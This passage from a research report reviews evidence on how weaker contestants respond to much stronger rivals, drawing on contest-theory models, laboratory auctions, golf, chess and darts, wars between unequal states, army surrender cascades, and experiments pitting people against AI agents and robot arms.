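The amounts don't fit very well, though. Disappointment should also make equals overspend, because they expect to win half the time. With the large prize, equals spent only 4% more than the standard model predicts, which limits $\beta$ to about 0.08. With $\beta$ that low, a favourite with a twofold advantage would still cut his spending by about 11%, almost exactly as much as in the standard model. He would spend as much as he does against an equal only if disappointment were much stronger and he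 were very overconfident. For example, if $\beta$ is 1 and the underdog expects to win a third of the time, the favourite must be certain that he will win.

Loss aversion is a related idea, but it concerns the effort itself. Suppose an underdog minds losing what she spends $\lambda$ times as much as she values gaining the same amount. In a lottery contest, if she spends $y$ against an effective effort of $z$ for a prize of $V$, her expected gain becomes

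$$\frac{y}{y+z}\,\bigl(V-\lambda z-y\bigr)$$

If losses hurt the weaker player $\lambda$ times as much as equal gains please her, she stays out when the favourite's effort $z$ is at least $V/\lambda$, where $V$ is the prize. Without loss aversion, she stays out only when $z$ is at least $V$. If losses hurt twice as much, effort worth half the prize is enough to keep her out. A favourite three times as able exceeds that threshold even in the standard model, with effort worth 56% of the prize.

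Disappointment aversion gives a weaker contestant a little more reason to compete, while loss aversion can make her quit at a gap where a purely calculating person would go on.

### Larger gaps and people who quit

A few other experiments suggest that the favourite relaxes once the gap is large enough. March and Sahm describe an experiment by Rockenbach and Waligora in which effort cost weaker players two or four times as much as stronger ones. At a twofold gap, only the weaker players spent less than equally matched players did. At a fourfold gap, both sides spent less. Both sides also spent less than equally matched players in Fonseca's experiment, where the gap was seven to three, though March and Sahm note that the prize was only 20 pence.

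The best laboratory evidence of quitting comes from Müller and Schotter's *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations* (2010), which tested a theory about how to divide prize money among several winners. The theory predicts that effort rises smoothly with ability. Participants' average effort was close to the prediction, but people with low ability dropped out and made little or no effort, while people with high ability tried harder than predicted.

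This supports the claim that underdogs quit and contradicts the claim that favourites relax. It also shows that the averages in the other studies could be misleading. An underdog group that spends 27% less on average could consist of people who all cut back by about a quarter, or of about a quarter who quit while the rest carry on as before. In March and Sahm's contests for the large prize, the underdogs' spending varied much more than anyone else's, with a standard deviation larger than its mean, so they were clearly not all responding in the same way.

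In *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2016), Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech tested whether a cap on bids or a rule settling ties in the weaker bidder's favour would keep that bidder competing in all-pay auctions.

A cap on bids can increase total effort. Suppose a prize is worth 200 pounds to the favourite and 100 to the underdog. Without a cap, their bids total 75 pounds on average and the underdog wins a quarter of the time. With a cap of 45 pounds and ties decided by a coin toss, the favourite can't outbid an underdog who bids the maximum. Both bid 45, for a total of 90, and each wins half the time.

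In the experiment, both measures significantly reduced discouragement, and caps could also raise total bids. This fits the theory that weaker bidders hold back because the favourite can always bid a little more. Most departures from equilibrium fitted a model in which each person assumes that others think one step less far ahead than they do.

### Why people spend more than they should

In most lottery experiments, people spend more than the theory predicts, even against equals. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 such studies and found significant overspending in 28. In the median study, people spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount, and significant overspending ranged from 10% to 256%. In rank-order tournaments, however, average effort is usually close to the prediction.

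Part of the overspending looks like error. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four people competed for 120 points, and each should have spent 22.5. They spent 29.3 on average when they had 60 points available and 21.0 when they had 40. Someone choosing at random would have averaged 30 and 20. Across the 30 studies, people overspent more when they had more to spend relative to the prize and when they faced more rivals.

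But some people also just like winning. In another experiment, Sheremeta asked participants to bid for a prize of zero, after telling them they would have to pay their bids and would get nothing for winning. More than 40% still bid, and those who did tended to have bid more for real prizes too.

This makes it hard to predict when an underdog will quit. If enjoyment of winning accounted for the whole 72%, she would compete as if the prize were worth 1.72 times its stated value. A favourite who is ten times as able and moves first would then need to commit 17% of the prize to shut her out, up from 10%, but that is still a fairly small share.

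An underdog in an experiment may also look determined when she is only confused, because someone whose best choice is to spend nothing can only make a mistake by spending too much. The experimenter usually gives her the money she bids with, which probably makes her more willing to spend it.

The 72% figure is for contests between equals, so it can't simply be added to a prediction for underdogs. In March and Sahm's experiment, underdogs spent 14% less than predicted when the prize was large.

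### Golf with and without Tiger Woods

Most of the field evidence concerns superstars. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. When he played, the other golfers scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round and about 0.8 strokes worse over the whole tournament. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing, and Brown found no evidence that media attention or riskier play explained it.

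The difference of 0.8 strokes is small, about 0.3% of the around 280 strokes a golfer takes over four rounds, but a single stroke can be worth a lot of prize money near the top of the field.

Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated the analysis and extended it to other sports. In the raw scores, highly ranked male golfers did six strokes worse over a tournament when Woods was playing, but much of that could be because he chose harder tournaments. After controls for the course, the weather, the prize money and the strength of the field, the difference was about 1.1 strokes.

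Researchers also dispute how certain that estimate is. Everyone in a tournament plays to the same hole positions on the same grass, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. A hundred scores from one tournament contain less information than a hundred from different tournaments. Connolly and Rendleman raised this objection to Brown's work and also pointed to tournaments she had left out. When Babington and colleagues allowed for both, the first-round effect on highly ranked players was only marginally significant and the whole-tournament effect was not significant.

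They then looked at the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn, who all dominated their sports at least as thoroughly as Woods. They found no reliable effect on highly ranked rivals in any of these cases.

But this is not good evidence that the effect is zero. For the whole-tournament scores of highly ranked men, the margin of error runs from about one stroke better to three strokes worse, which includes Brown's estimate. The estimate for the first rounds of Sörenstam's highly ranked rivals is also too imprecise to exclude an effect as large as the one Brown found for highly ranked men's first rounds. These studies can rule out a collapse in the performance of a superstar's rivals, but not a modest decline.

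In the men's downhill, the lowest-ranked skiers were eight percentage points more likely to finish when Maier raced. Babington and colleagues think this suggests that a superstar may help weaker rivals, who can watch his practice runs and copy his route. Those skiers were also about two seconds slower, although this could be chance. They could just as well have been skiing more carefully. Either way, they weren't taking desperate risks to catch up.

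Golf and skiing are also poor tests of whether people quit, because a rival who can't beat the superstar can still compete for second place. On the men's golf tour, the winner gets 18% of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8%. Babington and colleagues discuss a model in which, once one contestant becomes almost unbeatable, the others compete among themselves as if second prize were the only one.

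### When a strong rival helps

Competing against a superstar worsens performance in some sports and improves it in others. Drugov and Ryvkin list negative superstar effects in golf and chess, and positive ones in sprinting, athletics and swimming. In Hill's sprinting study, athletes ran faster in races that included Usain Bolt.

A faster rival may help a swimmer who can see them, either with pacing or by giving the swimmer someone to chase. *The Queen's Gambit* (Bilen and Matros, 2023) describes a study by Yamane and Hayashi of swimmers in adjacent lanes. A fast neighbour improved a swimmer's time in freestyle, where swimmers can see the next lane, but not in backstroke, where they mostly can't. Such help resembles the empowerment that Sorokin and Matros modelled, in which the leader's effort makes the trailing side's effort more useful. A golfer gets no such help from a superstar playing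 several holes away.

Bilen and Matros's own study separates two effects that other sports tend to mix. They analysed more than two million moves from elite chess tournaments between 1962 and 2019, featuring five superstars: Bobby Fischer, Anatoly Karpov, Garry Kasparov, Magnus Carlsen and Hou Yifan. They used a chess program to measure how far each move fell short of the best one available. They also trained a neural network to estimate each position's difficulty, to compare games of similar complexity.

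Players made more mistakes than expected when they faced the superstar. When they played each other in a tournament that included the superstar, they did better than usual if the superstar was only a little better than the field, and those ranked just below the superstar improved most. If the superstar was far ahead, top players made more mistakes and lost more often in these games.

The first result doesn't confirm the lottery model. Bilen and Matros's theory predicts a negative effect because they assume that a strong opponent intimidates. In their model, a superstar's ability makes her own effort count for more and also makes effort harder for her opponent, so ability counts twice. With equal prizes, an opponent a third as able wins 10% of the time, compared with 25% in the standard lottery model. Strong players also cause mistakes by setting difficult problems, and a measure of complexity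 may not fully capture that difficulty. The second result is more informative because the superstar isn't at the board.

Bilen and Matros cite a study by Archak, who found that contestants on Topcoder, an online programming competition site, tend to avoid competing against superstars. This is a form of dropping out, although these programmers can enter another contest instead. Bilen and Matros also summarise work by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016), in which tougher competition lowered the performance of less able programmers and raised that of the most able. In that work, the number of competitors changed rather than the ability gap between two people, so it tests the discouragement effect only indirectly.

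### Darts, where both sides are visible

Darts allows a better test of how each side responds, because a player's early throws don't depend on anything the opponent does and the scoring is exact. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* uses 4,776 professional matches from 2010 to 2020, with more than 400 players, and measures performance by the average score over the first nine darts of each leg (a single game within the match).

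The average favourite had a scoring record only 5.5% better than the underdog's, but favourites won two-thirds of the matches. When the ability ratio rose by 0.05 (one standard deviation), the underdog's average fell by about 0.75 points, from a mean of 97.6, and the favourite's rose by about 0.25 points. The standard story predicts the underdog's decline, but not the favourite's improvement. The effect on the favourite was more than twice as strong in the first half of the match as over the whole match, and it disappeared in the second half.

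Declining form could produce the same pattern without any discouragement, because a player whose form is declining has a larger gap to make up and also scores worse, even if his opponent has no effect on him. The study compares each player with his own average, which controls for permanent differences in skill but not for changes in form. However, the results barely change in further tests that control for ability in other ways.

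A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap in ability has a combined effect of about a fifth of the usual difference between the two players' scores, and this affects who wins. As the gap grows, the favourite's chance of winning rises faster than the betting odds imply, to around 90% in the most unequal matches. Betting odds often overstate outsiders' chances, though, so some of this difference may come from the odds. When the underdog had the advantage of throwing first, he scored better and the favourite did not do noticeably worse.

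### Lower effort and lower performance

Brown's interpretation is that golfers scored worse because Woods reduced their chance of winning and they made less effort, but nerves could also explain the scores. Babington and colleagues cite a study by Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo, who found that golfers paired with Woods didn't play worse than others. This is evidence against simple intimidation, since those golfers were closest to him. But it's also unclear why he would discourage players elsewhere on the course and not the ones beside him.

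The darts study has the same difficulty with favourites. Its explanation for why they do better against weak opponents is that close matches make them choke under pressure, or that they dread the regret of losing to someone much worse. The pressure explanation doesn't depend on effort, because choking could make players perform worse in an equal match than in an unequal one even if both try their hardest.

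The size of the change is also hard to interpret. Professionals have practised their skills for years, so a darts player who stopped caring might lose only a few points. A fall of 0.75 points could reflect a small lapse in concentration or a large loss of motivation. Sports results also don't show how much effort contestants make beforehand, such as how hard they train for a tournament they don't expect to win.

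A few field studies come closer to measuring effort. The darts paper cites basketball research by Lackner and colleagues, who counted personal fouls as a sign of effort and found that teams tried less hard when a stronger opponent awaited them in the next round. It also cites Chan, Li and Pierce, who found that differences in ability within sales departments improved the firm's results when pay depended on the team's sales, and hurt them when pay depended on individual sales. This suggests that working alongside a much better colleague is discouraging mainly when the two are competing.

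### How far the evidence reaches

The table sets the main results beside the four claims. A dash means that the study doesn't settle the point.

| Evidence | Underdog does less | Favourite does less | Total falls | Underdog quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March and Sahm, lottery, twofold gap | Yes, especially for a large prize | No clear change | Yes, by 7% and 14% | – |
| Müller and Schotter, many ability levels | Yes, at low ability | No, the able did too much | No, about as predicted | Yes, at low ability |
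| Brown and Babington and colleagues, golf | Perhaps, slightly worse scores | – | – | – |
| Bilen and Matros, chess | Yes, more mistakes | – | – | – |
| *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, darts | Yes, worse scores | No, slightly better scores | Slightly worse on average | – |

The most consistent finding is that underdogs try less, although swimmers and sprinters are exceptions. The claim that favourites relax is poorly supported, at least when the gap in ability is small, even though the standard models predict that both sides reduce their effort equally.

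None of these contests involves a vast gap in ability. In a lottery contest where both sides spend the same amount, the underdog has a 33% chance against a rival twice as able, 20% against one four times as able (the largest gap in the experiments above), and 1% against one a hundred times as able. In the most unequal darts matches, the underdog had about a 10% chance. In chess, a 200-point Elo lead is large for an elite tournament, and it gives the stronger player an expected score of 76%.

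The small gaps also make these experiments weak tests of the theory. For a twofold gap, the lottery model predicts that each side will cut its effort by only 11%, compared with two-thirds at a ratio of 10. March and Sahm were looking for a change of 28 points among people whose spending commonly varied by 150 points or more, so it isn't surprising that studies like theirs have found different results for the favourite. Larger gaps would make the predicted effects much easier to see. People might then cut their effort as the model predicts, or they might keep spending because they like to win.

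Professional sport is also limited as evidence because the people most likely to give up are missing from it. Anyone easily discouraged by stronger rivals has probably quit long before the televised rounds, and those who remain have spent years losing to better players and coming back. Their rivals are also only slightly better, because each tournament selects its entrants by ability.

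## How outmatched states and armies have behaved

Unlike golfers playing against Tiger Woods or students in a laboratory raffle, states and armies have faced much stronger opponents with their independence or their lives at stake. Some gave in within hours, others fought for months or years, and a few won. Their choices are harder to interpret than a golfer's score, because a state that submits may have lost heart or accepted better terms than it could expect from fighting.

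### Submission as a bargain

War destroys things that one side or the other could have kept, so both would do better to agree on the result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two people who can split $100 if they agree how. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31.

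The same reasoning applies when one side is much stronger. Let $p$ be the stronger side's chance of winning, and let $c_S$ and $c_W$ be what war would cost the stronger and the weaker side, as shares of the stake. If both sides care only about averages, they prefer peace whenever

$$p-c_S<\text{stronger side's share of the stake}<p+c_W$$

This range is as wide as the two sides' costs added together, so it exists at any odds.

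The lottery contest gives figures for the odds and the costs:

| Ability ratio | Weaker side's chance in a war | Both sides' spending in a war | Shares for the weaker side that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 37.5% | 6.3% to 43.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 16.5% | 0.8% to 17.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.01% to 2.0% |

At a ratio of 10, a weaker side that accepts 5% of the disputed land does six times as well as it could expect to by fighting. It makes no effort, so an observer who recorded only effort would count it as having dropped out.

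The division within the range depends on how the two sides bargain. In one version of Fearon's model, which the philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied to conflict between humans and AI, one state takes what it wants and the other must accept or fight. If the stronger state is the one taking and knows the weaker state's costs, it leaves only the 0.8%. The weaker state gets even that share only if it is willing to fight for it.

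The model also assumes that the two sides can divide whatever they are fighting over. Fearon thinks they usually can, because they can add money or other concessions to the deal. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Even independence can be divided, since a defeated country can keep its own courts and parliament while giving up control of its foreign policy.

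### Why weaker sides still fight

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states might miss a deal that both would prefer to war. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to lie about them.

Suppose the stake is worth 100 to each side, the weaker side has a 10% chance of winning a war, and war would cost the stronger side 2. War would cost the weaker side either 2 or 8, and the stronger side thinks these equally likely. The weaker side therefore expects to gain 8 by fighting if its cost is 2, and 2 if its cost is 8. It would accept an offer of 8 in either case, which would leave the stronger side with 92. If the stronger side offers 2 instead, it has an even chance of keeping 98 and an even chance of a war worth 88 to it, for an average of 93. So the stronger side makes the lower offer and accepts the risk of war.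 The weaker side can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is 2, because it would say so even if its cost were 8.

The two sides may also disagree about the odds. Before the war of 1904, which Japan won, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. He had better intelligence about the Russian forces, which Japan couldn't share without giving away its plans.

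A weaker state may fight a war it expects to lose, to show others that it is hard to conquer. Fearon suggests Finland and the Chechens as examples.

The second reason is that a state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to a deal. A state that expects to grow stronger can't commit itself to not demanding more later, and a declining rival may prefer to fight now. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if

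$$\delta p_2-p_1>c(1-\delta)^2$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, $\delta$ is the weight each state gives to the next period relative to this one, and $c$ is what war would cost the declining state, measured in periods of holding the entire stake. If $\delta$ is 0.9 and the rising state's chance goes from 50% to 60%, the declining state attacks unless war would cost it more than four periods' worth of the stake. If the declining state's chance is already down to 10%, it doesn't attack at this $\delta$, however much weaker it expects to become. This reason for war therefore applies mainly to states that are still fairly strong and expect to become underdogs.

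A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Suppose a weaker side would win 25% of the time if it attacked and 10% if it waited for the other side to attack. If war costs each side 5% of the stake, at least one side would gain by attacking under any peaceful division. Fearon doubts that this has caused many wars by itself, and thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

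Later work has qualified both reasons. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over supposedly indivisible things are really commitment problems too. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war depends partly on chance.

### How often unequal sides fight, and who wins

Very unequal pairs of states do seem to fight less often than near-equals. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Stuart Bremer compared pairs of states between 1816 and 1965, and found war more likely where neither had an overwhelming advantage. (Whether the two states were neighbours mattered more.)

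This fits the idea that weaker states submit, but there are other explanations. The two sides may find it easier to agree on who would win, or the weaker state may never do anything the stronger one objects to. The cost of war doesn't explain the pattern, at least in the lottery model, because near-equals would save the most by settling.

Unequal wars are still common. Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, measured by population and armed forces. The weaker side won about 29% of them. In a lottery contest with equal stakes, the weaker side would win 17% of the time at a ratio of five and less often at higher ratios. The weaker side's win rate also rose over time, from about 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to about 55% after 1950.

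Arreguín-Toft attributes weaker sides' victories to strategy. A side can fight directly, by trying to destroy the other's armed forces, or indirectly, by wearing down its will to continue, as guerrillas do. When both sides took the same approach, the stronger one won about 76% of the time. When they took opposite approaches, the weaker side won about 63% of the time. In a typical case of opposite approaches, an invader attacks with tanks and aircraft while its opponent avoids battle and waits for the invader to tire of the war.

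The most common alternative explanation is that the weaker side cares more about winning, which in the lottery contest can make up for a large gap in ability. Arreguín-Toft opens with Muhammad Ali's victory over George Foreman to show that strategy can matter when the stakes are equal, since he says both boxers were equally motivated. But the two explanations are hard to separate in real wars, because a guerrilla campaign only works if the guerrillas are willing to suffer for longer than their opponents.

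The figures have two problems. First, the percentages imply that the sides took opposite approaches in only about one war in eight, or roughly 25 wars, so a few different outcomes would change the 63% considerably. Second, the winner can depend on when the historian judges the outcome. The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book gives the quick American victory in Afghanistan in 2002 as an example of what the theory explains, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021.

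### Denmark and Finland

Denmark and Finland each had a little under four million people when a neighbouring great power attacked them. Finland was more heavily outnumbered, since the Soviet Union had about 170 million people and Germany about 80 million. Yet Finland fought for more than three months from 30 November 1939, while Denmark stopped fighting within a few hours on 9 April 1940.

Germany promised to respect Denmark's territory and political independence if it didn't resist, and threatened to bomb Copenhagen if it did. The king, government and parliament stayed in place under occupation until August 1943, when the government refused new German demands. Denmark gave up control of its foreign policy and security, but it kept far more than it could have expected after losing a war.

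The Soviet Union asked Finland for some islands, a naval base and land near Leningrad, and offered a larger area of less valuable land in return. Fearon uses this case to illustrate the commitment problem. The Finns were reluctant to give up the islands largely because they thought Stalin would use them to demand more. Such land changes the odds in the next war, so a small concession can lead to a large one. Fearon adds that this problem produces war only if the smallest possible transfer of land suddenly raises one side's military chances. If the two states could trade land in small steps, they could adjust the terms as the odds changed.

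The two countries also differed in terrain. Denmark is small and flat and borders Germany, and its capital was within easy reach of German ships and aircraft. In Finland, the Soviet army had to attack through snowy forest with few roads, or across a narrow, fortified strip of land. Finland had also called up its reserves during the weeks of negotiation, while the attack on Denmark came with little warning.

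Denmark's government expected no useful help from abroad, whereas some Finnish ministers hoped for foreign support and thought Stalin was bluffing. Finland therefore fought partly because some of its leaders misjudged Soviet intentions, although Finland's commander, Mannerheim, had urged the government to make concessions. Once the war began, the Soviet Union recognised a puppet government for Finland, which made surrender look even worse.

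About 25,000 Finns died, and Finland gave up around a tenth of its territory, more than Stalin had asked for. But it stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had let the Soviet Union station troops on their land in 1939, and the Soviets annexed all three in 1940. This suggests that the Finns were right not to trust Stalin's offer, although he might have treated Finland differently if it had agreed.

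### How surrender spreads through an army

This report has so far described each side as a single decision-maker, but an army can fall apart while its government still wants to fight. *Until the Bitter End* (Lehmann and Zhukov, 2017) treats surrender as a collective action problem, in which each soldier's best choice depends on what the others do.

Suppose a soldier rates a successful defence at +10, the harm from fighting at −6 and the harm from surrendering at −2. If he fights, he gets the +10 only if enough of his comrades fight too, so he should fight if he thinks the chance of that is above 40%. If he expects the enemy to mistreat prisoners, and so rates surrender at −5, he should fight if he thinks the chance is above 10%.

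Soldiers judge that chance partly from what other units have done, so surrender in one battle should lead to surrender in the next. Lehmann and Zhukov tested this with 1,720 observations from 597 battles in 82 conflicts between 1939 and 2011. Each observation recorded how many soldiers from one army surrendered to one opponent in one battle. They compared this number with earlier surrenders in the same war, controlling for the size of the battle and for fixed differences between armies and between wars.

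When earlier surrenders within the same army were one standard deviation higher, surrenders in the current battle were 0.27 standard deviations higher, a moderate effect. For surrenders by other armies fighting the same opponent, the corresponding increase was 0.24 standard deviations.

Lehmann and Zhukov simulated a Soviet army in an average summer battle of the Second World War. Expected surrenders were about 69,000 if none of its soldiers had surrendered earlier and 297,000 if 300,000 had, an increase of 330%. The baseline of no earlier surrenders makes this an extreme comparison.

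The weaker side's odds explained much less. National power had no reliable effect on surrender once Lehmann and Zhukov accounted for conditions in each battle, and neither did the ratio of troops on the spot. Heavy losses in earlier battles didn't predict surrender either. They conclude that commanders should worry less about how dangerous the fighting is and more about recent mass surrenders.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the estimates for earlier losses are very uncertain and can't exclude a real effect. Prisoner counts also include surrounded soldiers who had little choice. An army running out of food and ammunition may lose many prisoners in one battle after another even if its soldiers don't influence each other. The best-fitting version of the model gave old battles almost as much weight as recent ones, which is odd if soldiers are reacting to the latest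 news.

Soldiers, like Denmark, seem to care about the terms they can expect. Earlier surrenders had a clear effect on later ones when the opponent had ratified the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners, and no detectable effect when it had not. Lehmann and Zhukov call this evidence tentative. Soldiers were also more likely to surrender if senior officers in their own army had recently done so.

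Cascades can also bring down the stronger side. Lehmann and Zhukov mention the fall of Mosul, which a much larger Iraqi force abandoned to Islamic State in 2014. Contest models that treat each side as a single player with a fixed ability would not predict that.

### Fighters committed to a cause

Gómez, López-Rodríguez and Sheikh (2017) studied why some outmatched fighters don't give up. Their paper, *The devoted actor's will to fight and the spiritual dimension of human conflict*, combines research among people fighting Islamic State at the front with large online studies in Spain. It focuses on *sacred values*, which a person refuses to trade for money or comfort, and *identity fusion*, a feeling of being one with a group.

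The University of Michigan's research summary *The will to fight for and against ISIS* (2017) describes Islamic State fighters as often short of men and weapons but still difficult to fight. According to the summary, fighters on both sides were willing to die because they were committed to sacred values, were ready to abandon their families for those values, and believed their own group was spiritually stronger than the enemy. Tossell (2022) extended the work to 11 studies in six countries, with 3,285 participants, and found that people who felt spiritually stronger were more willing to fight and make sacrifices for others.

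Sacred values undermine the bargaining model because no compensation makes up for compromising on them. In a contest model, they act like a very large stake, which helps the weaker side only as far as its resources allow. Islamic State, for example, lost the last of its territory in Syria in 2019.

This research is better evidence of what people say than of what they do, because a person who says in a survey that he would die for a value may not do so. The samples at the front were small, and most of the participants in Spain had never been in combat. Fighters may also come to feel spiritually strong because they have already decided to stay.

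### The conflicts missing from the record

Lists of wars leave out weaker states that give in without fighting, which probably makes weaker sides look stronger than they are. Suppose 20 weak states have a 30% chance of beating their opponents and 80 have a 2% chance. If only the first 20 fight, weak states would win about 30% of the recorded wars, although the average chance across all 100 is 7.6%. Arreguín-Toft's 29% is a poor estimate of what a typical outmatched state could expect. His results on strategy have the same problem, since a weaker side is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare where it has mountains to hide in or a friendly state across the border.

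The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because stronger states choose their victims and may leave alone the weak states that would be hardest to defeat. Switzerland's absence from the wars of 1940 doesn't mean it was unwilling to fight.

The same problem affects the evidence on soldiers. Lehmann and Zhukov's data cover only battles, so they provide little evidence about armies that never fought one. Researchers who interview fighters at the front miss those who deserted or never joined.

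## How people compete against machines

People compete against machines in laboratory experiments and in fields such as hacking, programming and design. The experiments measure effort fairly well, but the machines in them are rarely much better than their human opponents. In Go, chess and hacking competitions, some programs are far better than almost everyone, but researchers mostly observe who takes part and how well they do, rather than how hard they try.

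### A bidding war with an unseen opponent

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran a live all-pay auction with 1,395 people in the UK. The participants were in 1,033 pairs, some with two people and others with a person and an AI agent. Each pair played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points. Bids rose in steps of five. Either player, including the leader, could raise at any time, but only the player who was behind could give up. When a round ended, both players paid their final bids.

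These rules can push bids above the value of the prize. A player who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 by giving up, but only 5 by winning with a bid of 105. The average winning bid was above 100 in about one pair in seven.

Someone who bids less against a machine may be reacting to how it plays or to the knowledge that it is a machine. To separate the two, Ferraz and Houf varied the instructions and the opponent independently, as far as they could without lying. Some participants read that they would face a human, an AI trained to imitate humans, or an AI trained to play optimally. Others read that two of these types were equally likely, or were told only that they had "an opponent". Participants who read "human or AI trained to play optimally", for example, could face either one. Comparing participants who faced the same kind of opponent but read different instructions isolates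 the effect of the instructions.

| | Winning bid | Raises per round while ahead | Replies per round when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information, human opponent | 56.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Change if told the opponent was or might be human | +6.7 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Change if told it was or might be an optimising machine | −8.8 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

The figures are medians. The labels "an AI" and "an AI trained to imitate humans" had no detectable effect on the winning bid.

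The fall of 8.8 points was probably not discouragement, judging by the other two columns. Only a player who is behind can quit, and the labels had no detectable effect on how often people replied when behind. People who expected an optimising machine mostly held back when they were already winning. Ferraz and Houf suggest that pushing further may have seemed futile against a perfect player, though their data can't show whether this is the reason. They did not plan the split between raises and replies in advance, so that finding needs confirming.

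The machines were not far superior. The imitating agent won 51.3% of its rounds and the optimising agent 49.9%. Each point cost both sides the same, so there was no ability gap like the one in the contest models, and a machine could do better only by choosing more wisely when to stop. The optimising agent earned more on average but still finished most of its pairings with a loss.

Actually facing a machine lowered the median winning bid by 9.3 points, whatever the instructions. But the people in those pairs raised the bidding about as much as people facing humans did, so the agents' bidding seems to explain the fall. Pairs with an agent also rarely settled into taking turns winning with low bids. Both players finished with a profit in 15% of human pairs and 5% of pairs with an agent.

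Two details make the label effect harder to interpret. All the sessions that mentioned an optimising machine took place on four days in March 2026, when only some of the other sessions ran, so part of the effect could reflect who signed up that week. Also, 61% of the people who had read that their opponent was definitely human guessed afterwards that it was an AI, so the wording seems to matter even to people who end up not believing it.

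### Racing a robot arm

An earlier experiment varied how good the machine was. Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, had 60 people race a robot arm for ten rounds of two minutes each. Both sides counted the letter G in strings of text and put a block in the matching bin, scoring a point for each correct answer. The robot's speed changed from round to round, giving it a final score of between about 5 and 45. The prize also changed, from 10 cents to $3.80. A lottery then decided who won, and the person's chance was

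$$p=\frac{50+h-m}{100}$$

where $h$ is the person's score and $m$ is the robot's.

In the lottery contest and the rank-order tournament, extra effort changes the odds less when the opponents are unequal, so even someone who cares only about money tries less hard. In the contest against the robot, each extra point adds one percentage point to the person's chance of winning, whether the robot scores 5 or 45. Someone who weighs only the money against the work should ignore the robot's speed. If people still slow down against a faster robot, they must have some other reason.

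Kshirsagar and colleagues expected this to be loss aversion about the prize, the same dislike of disappointment that March and Sahm used to explain their underdogs. Suppose that losing hurts $\lambda$ times as much as winning pleases, with both measured against what the person expected. A chance $p$ of winning a prize $V$ is then worth

$$V\bigl[p-(\lambda-1)\,p(1-p)\bigr]$$

The part after the minus sign is the expected disappointment, which is largest at even odds. Someone who scores 20 has a 25% chance of beating the fastest robot, so another point moves them closer to even odds and raises their expected disappointment. They have a 65% chance of beating the slowest robot, so another point moves them further from even odds and lowers it. If $\lambda$ is 2, another point is worth half its money value against the fastest robot and 1.3 times its money value against the slowest.

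People scored 20.4 on average. When the robot's score rose from 5 to 45, their scores fell by 1.7 points, or 8.4%. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.002$). Kshirsagar and colleagues also reanalysed data from Gill and Prowse's competition between people and found almost the same average fall for each extra point the rival scored, though that estimate is less certain. On this evidence, a fast robot discourages people about as much as a fast human does.

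Loss aversion doesn't fit the rest of the results well. It should make the robot's speed matter more when the prize is larger, but there was no sign of that, and the prize had no detectable effect on people's scores. Kshirsagar and colleagues suggest that people may have cared more about winning than about the money, perhaps because a robotic voice announced their chance of winning every five seconds.

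The participants' comments suggest other explanations. One worked less against fast robots because "my efforts would have less gain", which was false under the rules. Another found it nerve-racking to watch the robot's score rise. A third skipped rounds that paid too little or looked too hard. In six of the ten rounds at least one person scored zero, so a few people probably did quit. People also rated their competence lower after racing a faster robot, even after controlling for their own performance.

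The study drew its 60 participants from a student pool, so it needs repeating. Ferraz and Houf's experiment doesn't serve as a replication because its two agents played almost equally well.

### After seeing a better machine

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) came closer to measuring people's willingness to take part. It asked 296 people to improve simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. Other participants then stated how much they would pay to play each game, and the designer received that amount. A random two-thirds of the designers also watched an AI write the instructions on its own. Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designs.

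Designers could pay to do a design task instead of skipping it, and the amount they offered measured how much they wanted to do it. Watching the AI had no detectable effect on their offers. Buyers in a later study rated the games designers made after watching the AI as more fun, creative and polished, but the designers took slightly less pride in them.

This is weak evidence about contests, because the AI's success did not reduce the designers' earnings. Each designer earned whatever a buyer offered for their own game, so they were not competing with the AI for a prize that its success made them less likely to win.

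The designers had also misjudged the gap. Before seeing the AI's idea, they expected their own games to fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and creative professionals in a second study expected a lead of 17 cents. A gap in ability can discourage people only once they know about it, and both groups changed their minds as soon as they read a single idea from the AI.

### People who leave

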